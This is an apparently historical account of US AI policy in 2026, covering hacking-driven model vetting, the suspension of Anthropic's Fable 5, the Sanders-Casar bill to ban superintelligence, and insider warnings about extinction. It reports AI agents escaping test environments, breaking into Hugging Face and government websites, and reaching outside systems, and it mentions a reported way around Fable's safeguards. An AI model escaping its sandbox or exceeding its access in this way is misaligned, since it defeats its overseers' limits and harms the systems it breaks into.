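Mythos changed the administration's policy by raising fears of hacking. Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, on 17 April. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports a concern that criminals could use such models to break into the US financial system. Officials also saw that banks and agencies could use the models to find their own weaknesses first. Only weeks before the meeting, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic by declaring it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

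By early May, the Commerce Department had agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the White House was drafting an order on vetting new models before release. Its advisers disagreed about how far to go. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, recounts that the economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the plan to the approval of new drugs, and Wiles publicly rebuked him for it. In a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, asked for tests and government approval of powerful models.

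Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with company heads beside him, but called off the signing that morning. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had all spoken to him in the previous day or so. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source as saying that "the whole thing was unnecessary" and "just something doomers wanted".

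The source was wrong about who wanted the plan. Nobody calls Bessent a doomer, but *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had been privately alarmed at how slowly the work was going. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan, while two of their competitors lobbied against it, so commercial interest may have affected both sides. "Doomer" had become a way to discredit any proposal for oversight, including one from the Treasury.

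Trump signed a weaker version 12 days later. The companies would share models for up to 30 days instead of 90. The table compares the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), with Biden's order.

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold |
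| Who decides | Anyone can apply the formula | The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials |
| What companies do | Must report their training runs, security and test results | May give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Dangers named | Weapons, software attacks, loss of human control | Software attacks |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and the text disclaims any licensing requirement |

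The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. It was the first for the White House, but CAISI had been testing models all along. The legal journal Just Security points out that Trump, like Biden, could not have made licensing compulsory without a statute. His officials found a statute to use within ten days.

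### Anthropic's models disappear and return

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of a stronger model called Mythos 5. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the release several times beforehand and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found what they regarded as a way around Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026).

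The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Under export control law, giving a foreign national access to a restricted technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It received the order at 5:21 p.m., and both models were off by 10 p.m.

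Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the reported flaw let users discover weaknesses in software by asking Fable to read the software and repair them. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor weaknesses, all already known, and found that other public models could detect them too. The Decoder reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who examined Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, wrote on LinkedIn that the government had greatly overreacted. Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that nobody could fix the supposed flaw, because an AI that writes secure code must be able to recognise insecure code.

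On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the remaining controls, Fox Business reported, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, fix them and work with the government on future releases. Nobody has publicly explained how the government resolved its concerns about a flaw that Anthropic had called trivial.

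OpenAI got similar treatment without a formal order. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and received permission for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the result licensing in all but name. The think tank is close to the Democrats, but it had evidence, because companies now waited for officials' consent. The administration completed its "voluntary framework" in August and kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) said that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

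### What caused the turn

The new hacking abilities of AI models explain most of the change in policy. The administration began to act when it learned about Mythos, gave the work to the Treasury and the intelligence agencies, and defined the models it cared about by how well they could attack computers. It also restricted OpenAI's next model, which it would have had no reason to do if Mythos had been only a pretext for punishing Anthropic.

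Amazon's report accounts for the timing of the events of 12 June. The capability alone can't explain them, since officials had known about it for two months and let Fable come out. This explanation holds even if the flaw wasn't serious, as long as officials believed it was. Officials may also have worried about China. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) collects press accounts that name unauthorised Chinese access as a concern, and an export control is a natural response to that.

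Bad relations with Anthropic probably made the response harsher. Sacks said, as Fortune reported on 14 June, that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, that the administration had acted reluctantly, and that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with it. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused (*They screwed us*, 2026). Both sides had reason to slant their accounts. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking as Mythos, and Kahn found that officials had examined OpenAI's plans to widen access to it less closely. If relations had been better, the administration would more likely have asked Anthropic for a few days' delay, roughly what it asked of OpenAI two weeks later.

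Arguments about loss of control explain very little. The June order does not mention it, and the export controls let Anthropic keep training and running the same models. An official who thought Fable might escape human control would probably not have been satisfied with restricting foreigners' access to it.

Days before the withdrawal, Amodei had published an essay proposing that the government regulate AI models somewhat as it does aircraft. Independent experts would have to test the largest models for four dangers (software attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and officials could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Some people said that Anthropic had got what it asked for, but the White House had written its own order before the essay appeared. Anthropic also wanted a law with clear standards and protection against political favouritism,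 and instead received an unexplained letter on a Friday evening.

The advocates' influence came earlier. Anthropic's leaders feared powerful AI, so they tested Mythos for dangerous abilities, held it back from the public and briefed officials about it. A less fearful company might have advertised Mythos as a tool for programmers. The government would still have learned about such abilities before long, because GPT-5.5 was released within weeks and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it. So the advocates, through Anthropic's staff, probably gave officials a few weeks' or months' warning. They also deserve part of the credit for CAISI, which was ready to sign testing agreements because Biden's administration had created it.

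### The attacks on effective altruism

After Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026, officials criticised effective altruism, the movement behind much of the safety research. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), a senior Pentagon official dismissed the extinction warning as a "doom loop". In mid-September, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini quotes these remarks and a complaint by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that effective altruists had used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military. Hegseth first made that complaint in February, during the fight over Anthropic's contract.

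The charge about the military was mostly wrong. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons reflected worries about civil liberties and unreliable machines, and many people who have never heard of effective altruism share those worries. But the effective altruist label was politically useful. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left, and describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it led to laws.

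The attacks don't seem to have worked. A *Politico* poll that month found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and concern had grown since the attacks began. The attacks may not have caused that growth, though, since tens of millions of people were reading Coxon's warning at the same time.

### Talks with China

Even in September, the month of the White House accord, Trump rejected an international slowdown, but he was more willing to discuss AI risk with China. Advocates had wanted such talks for years, and most officials had thought the idea naive. In April 2026 Bessent had attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists to a panel on AI risk, accusing him of letting "foreign nationals" tell Americans how to regulate AI. Sanders was surprised to learn that AI safety was on the agenda for Trump's coming summit with President Xi Jinping.

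After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement contained this promise.

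The hotline for incidents and the word "superintelligence" are weak evidence that advocates influenced the agreements. Many advocates had asked for something close to the hotline, and Bostrom made the word famous, but by 2026 AI companies used it in their advertising, and the two governments had earlier arms control as a model. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers would want to avoid an accident caused by each other's software even if nobody had written about extinction. The agreements also don't restrict anyone's research, which Yudkowsky and Soares most want to stop.

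### Did the advocates provoke the backlash?

Some critics blame the advocates for the administration's hostility. They argue that AI safety came to look like one faction's plot because donors paid for staff in Congress, a think tank drafted part of a president's order, and executives predicted disaster while asking for licences. Vance's 2024 remarks partly support this, since he gave the executives' warnings as the reason for his suspicion. Anthropic also hired several of Biden's AI officials, including Tarun Chhabra, which made it easier to treat the company as an arm of the Democratic Party.

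The timing supports the objection less well. Republicans opposed Biden's order mainly because it came from Biden, regulated an industry and dealt with discrimination. Trump "just hates regulation", as one of Axios's sources put it. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had money in AI and wanted to beat China. These motives would have been enough for Trump to repeal the order in 2025, whatever the advocates had done.

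The administration's officials resented the advocates' money, access and links to Democrats more than their message. Blunt language does not seem to have caused the trouble. Sacks and Hegseth mostly attacked Anthropic, which speaks cautiously and sells to the government, and said much less about MIRI, which wants to shut the whole field down. Bannon speaks about AI at least as harshly as any researcher and remained welcome on the right. Soares complained in June that mild essays like Amodei's keep the public calm by giving loss of control only a single line. Republican voters were also receptive. In a poll the Future of Life Institute published the day after Trump called off the signing, 79% of them wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The institute is an advocacy group and chose the questions, but the margins are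 large.

Defenders reply that officials insulted the advocates but adopted part of their programme. By the end of 2026 the government tested frontier models before release, could in practice delay them, and had a channel for contacting Beijing about incidents. By the standard of Amodei's June proposal, this was real progress from 2025. But the public text covers only one of his four dangers, and the rules are secret and depend on the goodwill of whoever is in office. Officials had adopted these policies mostly because they worried about hackers and China, which did not require them to share the advocates' beliefs or stop insulting them.

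The hostility still made it harder for officials to judge models. Saif Khan, who had helped to design the chip controls, told Politico in an interview quoted by PYMNTS that officials had dismissed the risks and so had neither prepared nor hired the experts they needed. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Khan served under Biden and is hardly neutral, but the events of 12 June fit his description. Officials who had spent 2025 mocking safety tests had to judge a technical report overnight, with no published standard for what counted as a dangerous flaw.

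## Senator Sanders and the bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders went to the people who had been warning about AI for years, while Trump's officials learned about dangerous models mainly from the companies that built them. Sanders is a Vermont independent who sides with the Democrats and has twice run for president. He visited MIRI, made a video with Yudkowsky and, in September 2026, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

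### What Sanders already believed

Sanders had campaigned against concentrated wealth for decades, and he saw AI as another case of it. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes him saying that the richest people in the world were pushing the technology to get even richer and more powerful, which he called "issue number one". He also feared for jobs, and in a 2026 Senate speech archived on govinfo he cited his staff's warning about the loss of 100 million American jobs over ten years. Their estimate included 47% of truck drivers, 64% of accountants and 89% of fast food workers.

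In July 2025 Sanders gave an interview to the technology site Gizmodo, mostly about unemployment and inequality. He said he had spoken by phone two hours earlier with one of the world's leading AI experts, whom he did not name. He also said that some very knowledgeable people worried that humans would be unable to control AI, which he called "kind of the doomsday scenario". He himself expected severe job losses, but he attributed the fear of losing control to others.

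By the time of that interview, Sanders had heard an expert's warning but did not yet present it as his own view. He was already worried about AI for other reasons, so the doomers did not have to interest him in the subject.

### The book and the statement of 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for readers with no background in AI. It became a *New York Times* bestseller. The middle chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its makers. In the last part, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a treaty under which countries would gather the most advanced AI chips in monitored sites. They suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 anywhere else. They would also ban publishing research into more powerful AI methods, and they want governments to be willing, as a last resort, to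 destroy a data centre that defies the treaty.

Two months later, MIRI's researchers turned this into draft treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and track chips to detect violations. For people who find the book too certain, they asked how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%.

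The Future of Life Institute's simpler statement of October 2025 called in one sentence for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as they had the one-sentence statement of 2023. So did Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Most of these other signatories had no standing among AI researchers, but they could reach audiences that had never heard of Bengio.

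### Berkeley, data centres and a panel with Chinese scientists

In the autumn of 2025, Sanders discussed AI with Hinton before an audience at Georgetown University. Early in 2026 he visited MIRI in Berkeley and published a video of his conversation with Yudkowsky and other researchers. Historians usually have little evidence of such contacts beyond the advocates' own claims, but in this case the senator made the record public himself.

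On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to stop the building or upgrading of AI data centres. The moratorium would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended it, according to the bill's main clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* describes the proposal in the context of an energy crisis and the rapid construction of AI infrastructure. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), went to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chaired.

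The doomers' influence is visible in the bill's findings, the section where legislators give their reasons for a law. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), dated the day before, quotes the pause letter of 2023 and the superintelligence statement of 2025. The quotations prove that the drafters knew of the advocates' writings. They are much weaker evidence that those writings caused the bill, because sponsors often collect supportive quotations after settling on a policy. Sanders also had enough reasons to oppose data centres without any fear of extinction.

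Another clause of the bill would have banned exports of advanced chips to any country without laws to protect workers and the environment and to protect humanity from "existential risks". A senator interested only in electricity bills and jobs would have had little reason to include existential risks in a rule about exports.

On 29 April Sanders held a panel in Washington with Max Tegmark, the machine learning researcher David Krueger and two Chinese scientists. Bessent accused him of letting foreigners instruct Americans on regulation. Supporters of a treaty can hardly avoid that accusation, because a treaty would not achieve their aims without China. Less than five months later, Bessent's government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI, though it had not agreed to the limits Sanders wanted.

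### What the bill would ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

The sponsors' early summary and the later text seem to define superintelligence differently. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the later text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only matched human performance would therefore meet the summary's definition but perhaps not the bill's. The difference already had practical relevance,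 because OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

Both versions have a second definition, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary adds that this includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A system could meet this definition without being better than people at most tasks.

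The sponsors also wanted to stop development well before that point. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe several of the six listed traits:

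- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The first and last of these could set off an intelligence explosion. The doomers worry about deception because a system that can deceive its makers can also hide a wrong goal from them.

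The bill's separate pause would begin at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Biden's order called only for companies to report their training, and its threshold was ten times higher. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice the bill's threshold, so companies could not develop even a new model of that size. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, but it allows companies to keep building them.

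The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by understaffing the department, and one who disliked the law could try to end it early with weak rules. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before release. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

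Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors also mention export controls to prevent its development abroad.

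The table compares the bill with the proposals of 2025.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Research leading to superintelligence, and unmonitored groups of more than eight top chips | Indefinitely | Worldwide, by treaty |
| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
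| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, and dangerous research | Until development can proceed without the risks | In a coalition led by the United States and China |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits; for a time, development of systems at or above 10^25 operations | Permanently, except for the pause | In the United States at once, elsewhere by agreement |

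Sanders and Casar proposed a stricter ban than the statement, whose signatories would lift the prohibition under some conditions. But an American ban would not stop a laboratory in another country, so they asked for less than MIRI on the point that matters most to Yudkowsky. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Supporters can reply that American companies build most of the leading models, and that a country that has stopped its own companies can credibly ask other countries to stop theirs.

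### Who supplied the idea

According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, ControlAI, an advocacy nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, openly drafted a similar bill in Britain, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Bills of this kind very rarely become law. There is no comparable evidence that MIRI or anyone else outside Congress drafted the American bill.

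Part of the bill's language may have come from other senators. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the government test advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, they defined superintelligence partly by its ability to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in most domains, which is almost the phrase in Sanders and Casar's summary. They also asked officials for ways of "preventing or managing" superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Sanders's staff could have found the definition there, but not the outright ban. The ban most likely came from the 2025 statement, which they had already quoted in March.

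Sanders's older beliefs explain much of the bill. He had wanted to restrain the technology companies before he met Yudkowsky, and he and Casar said in their announcement that they meant to stop "AI oligarchs". The bill's first definition suits someone worried mostly about work, since a machine that matches people at most tasks could take most jobs. But the sponsors also wanted to ban machines that can disobey an order to shut down. Fear of unemployment would not lead a senator to worry about that, so this part of the bill comes from the argument about loss of control.

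His language had changed too. In 2025 he reported some experts' fears and stressed that others disagreed. When he introduced the bill, he still cited experts but no longer mentioned any disagreement: "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity." He may have come to believe this partly because he went looking for people who would confirm his distrust of the companies. If so, the researchers were a less important cause of his hostility to the industry, but they still told him what to fear and what to ask for.

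The strongest rival explanation for the bill is the escape of OpenAI agents from a test in July 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes the incident at length and presents the bill as a response to it and to similar cases at Anthropic and Meta. The escape probably explains why Sanders acted in September, but it can't explain the trip to Berkeley, the findings in the March bill or the April panel, which all came earlier. Other officials treated the escape mainly as a computer security problem, while Sanders treated it as the first sign of what Yudkowsky had described. He would have been less likely to do so if he had not spent the previous year talking to people who expected it.

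Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, five days after the announcement. His resignation set off the public alarm that month and may have drawn attention to the bill, but it did not cause Sanders to propose one.

Without the researchers, Sanders would almost certainly still have fought data centres and tried to tax AI companies. In June 2026 he had proposed a public wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. A bill to ban superintelligence would have been much less likely by that September. It might have come later in the autumn, perhaps from someone else, when frightened voters and potential presidential candidates were paying attention.

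### Objections from the left, from libertarians and from safety advocates

Some people on the left think Sanders has fallen for a sales pitch that flatters the companies and distracts from present harms. This criticism has some force because in the announcement he cited executives' admissions that they did not fully understand AI as a main reason to act, although he distrusts what they say about almost everything else.

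The objection is weaker against the bill. An executive might like to be thought dangerous, but is unlikely to want a law that could dissolve the company and send its staff to prison. Sanders did not drop his other concerns either, and introduced the wealth fund bill after his visit to MIRI. The two bills are hard to reconcile, though, because the fund would presumably be worth more if the AI companies prospered, while the ban would stop them from building the product on which much of their value depends.

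*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, criticized the bill's drafting. The sponsors had said in September that existing models could automate research to build smarter AI and could hack into computers by circumventing restrictions. The bill forbids both abilities, so by the sponsors' own description it would outlaw models that companies already sell. *Reason* also noted that the bill would criminalize reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and that it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it.

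These are good objections to the text, though the sponsors may not mind the first one. They regard today's best models as too dangerous to leave as they are, and they wanted the department to supervise the removal of such abilities. The phrase "could lead to" is a bigger problem. A researcher could argue that almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence, and people who risk 20 years in prison need to know what the bill prohibits.

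Gary Marcus, who had sat beside Altman at the 2023 Senate hearing, agreed with part of the plan. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supported an AI agency and thought a temporary pause of even several years might be necessary, but rejected a permanent ban by one country. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. Roll Call quotes him as preferring "a more measured approach". He agreed with the sponsors that AI was dangerous, and three weeks earlier had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

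Safety advocates who work with both parties have another reason for unease, because Republicans who might accept Yudkowsky and Soares's argument may reject it when Sanders pairs it with a new federal department and a speech about oligarchs. Sanders blames greedy owners, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone even if a public-spirited group built it. Trump's officials were already presenting AI safety as a left-wing cause.

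Sanders also gained allies that think tanks had not. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill by name. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current course. Endorsements from people who help build these systems are useful to Sanders because opponents might otherwise dismiss him as ignorant of the technology.

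### From persuading experts to persuading voters

For most of their history the doomers tried to convince a few important people. By 2025 many had concluded that this was too slow or had failed, and groups such as MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had turned to the public. The new communicators needed an audience that trusted them, but they did not need to be AI experts. Sanders had such an audience, while few people outside a small circle trusted Yudkowsky.

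This approach suits a simple demand. Few voters want to compare reporting thresholds for training runs, but they can understand Sanders's call to "slow it down" without explanation. The approach also gives advocates less control over their argument. An official who receives a technical memo may copy its wording into an order, as Biden's staff apparently did with RAND's drafts, while a popular politician adapts the idea to what supporters already care about, which in Sanders's case was billionaires.

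Conservatives were adapting it too. Axios noted that Sanders and Bannon were already united in opposing data centres. On 15 September Sanders spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation. According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, he attended an AI conference that week alongside Republicans, including Bannon. On 16 September he brought experts to the Capitol to brief other senators.

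The two sides agree that a few companies should not decide the matter alone, and many on both sides fear for jobs and children. They agree less about remedies. In the spring, Bannon and other Trump supporters had asked for tests and government approval of powerful models, which falls well short of a permanent ban. A treaty with China is also difficult for politicians who have spent years calling Beijing an enemy. The coalition has so far been better at defeating measures, such as the preemption clause in 2025, than at passing them.

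Democrats were also divided. Representative Ro Khanna of California asked for less than a ban: an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, both possible presidential candidates, took their own steps on AI regulation in the same weeks. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives saw the ban as a top priority for Congress and for the party's potential 2028 candidates. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. If they do, the bill could affect what the next president promises, even though it has no chance of passing.

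### The bill in December 2026

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. It was unlikely to pass from the start, because Republicans controlled both chambers and lawmakers had failed to agree even on much weaker AI rules. In the week Sanders introduced it, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Preference attainment therefore depends on whether it is assessed against Sanders's proposal, which was close to what MIRI had asked for, or against federal law, which had not changed.

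Casar had begun to look for a narrower measure. In early November, a day after METR published its finding that research at Anthropic had accelerated, he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The timing is weak evidence that METR's work influenced him, though he already had a bill covering the subject. A few days later, he said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against RSI should be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican votes. When asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which does not define RSI. That bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it.

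## The insiders' warnings of 2026, the stalled Senate bill and the White House accord

Sanders and Casar presented their ban as a response to an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, the company's AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download. By the end of September, AI company employees had publicly warned of extinction, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to slow down, and President Trump had signed an agreement with the industry. By early December, Congress had still not passed an AI safety law.

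### From the July breach to Amodei's essay

The breach fell far short of the takeover that Yudkowsky predicts, but the agents had acted outside the limits their makers set. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the breach and that executives, who wanted faster testing, ignored them. A nonprofit and a law firm later sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. They also cite SB 53, the state's AI safety law, to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own.

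More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking for a way to slow development. The request suits people who fear AI but accept the argument about competitors. The petition had fewer signatures than the 2018 Google letter against Project Maven, and its signers worked for several employers, so no single company faced the same pressure. The Google employees had also asked for something their employer could do by itself.

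On 18 August, before the alarm of September, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards. The July breach probably prompted the halt.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

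Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and gave up his shares when he left, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Two colleagues, neither of whom resigned, confirmed his account. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and Samuel Marks wrote that this could happen within a few years.

The public learned from these posts that people inside a leading company held a belief many outsiders had taken for a fringe view or a sales pitch, though the posts contained no new evidence about the danger. They also show how ideas can reach policy makers through company staff. Hubinger had been a researcher at MIRI before joining Anthropic, so an argument MIRI had developed reached senators through an employee of a company MIRI would like to shut down.

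Other insiders had resigned in protest before. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's alignment work, left in May 2024 and complained that the company was putting products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo had left a month earlier, prepared to lose his shares. Senators held a hearing with former insiders that September. The warnings of 2026 caused far more alarm, most likely because AI agents had by then broken into real computers. The day after Coxon's post, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached outside systems during a security test, the fourth such incident it had reported. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites.

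On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but, as Lau and colleagues note, made no similar promise.

Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable in January. His change of position followed the petition, the July breach, incidents at Anthropic and, four days before the essay, Coxon's resignation. The timing alone doesn't show how much each influenced him. The promise about evaluators was specific enough for outsiders to check, and Anthropic kept it in October by giving METR staff desks and access. Amodei gave no measure of speed for the promised slowdown, and METR found in November that Anthropic's research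 had accelerated. This suggests that the essay changed what Anthropic said more than how it worked.

OpenAI did more, at least for a while. It paused training of its most capable models and announced on 28 September that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Lau and colleagues date the pause to 25 September, but OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it lasted from 20 September to 1 October and that the reason was a research model that had gained limited internet access. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman told CNBC on 29 September. The incident explains the pause better than Altman's agreement with Amodei does, though having just promised to slow down may have made it harder to carry on as usual. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

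The promises also created a legal problem. On 19 September four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action accusing the companies behind them of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Antitrust law generally treats agreements between rivals to hold back their products as suspect, whatever the reason. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it shows a difficulty with Amodei's plan. If no company will slow down alone, and agreeing to slow down together is legally risky, the companies need a government to arrange it.

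### Alarm in Congress

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

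The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Incrementalists see the same risk in blunt language. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, partly because it would mean staff didn't have to learn about AI.

Johnson was the bigger obstacle. He controlled what the House voted on, and it had only four more working days before the November elections. On 15 September he said that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The day before, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

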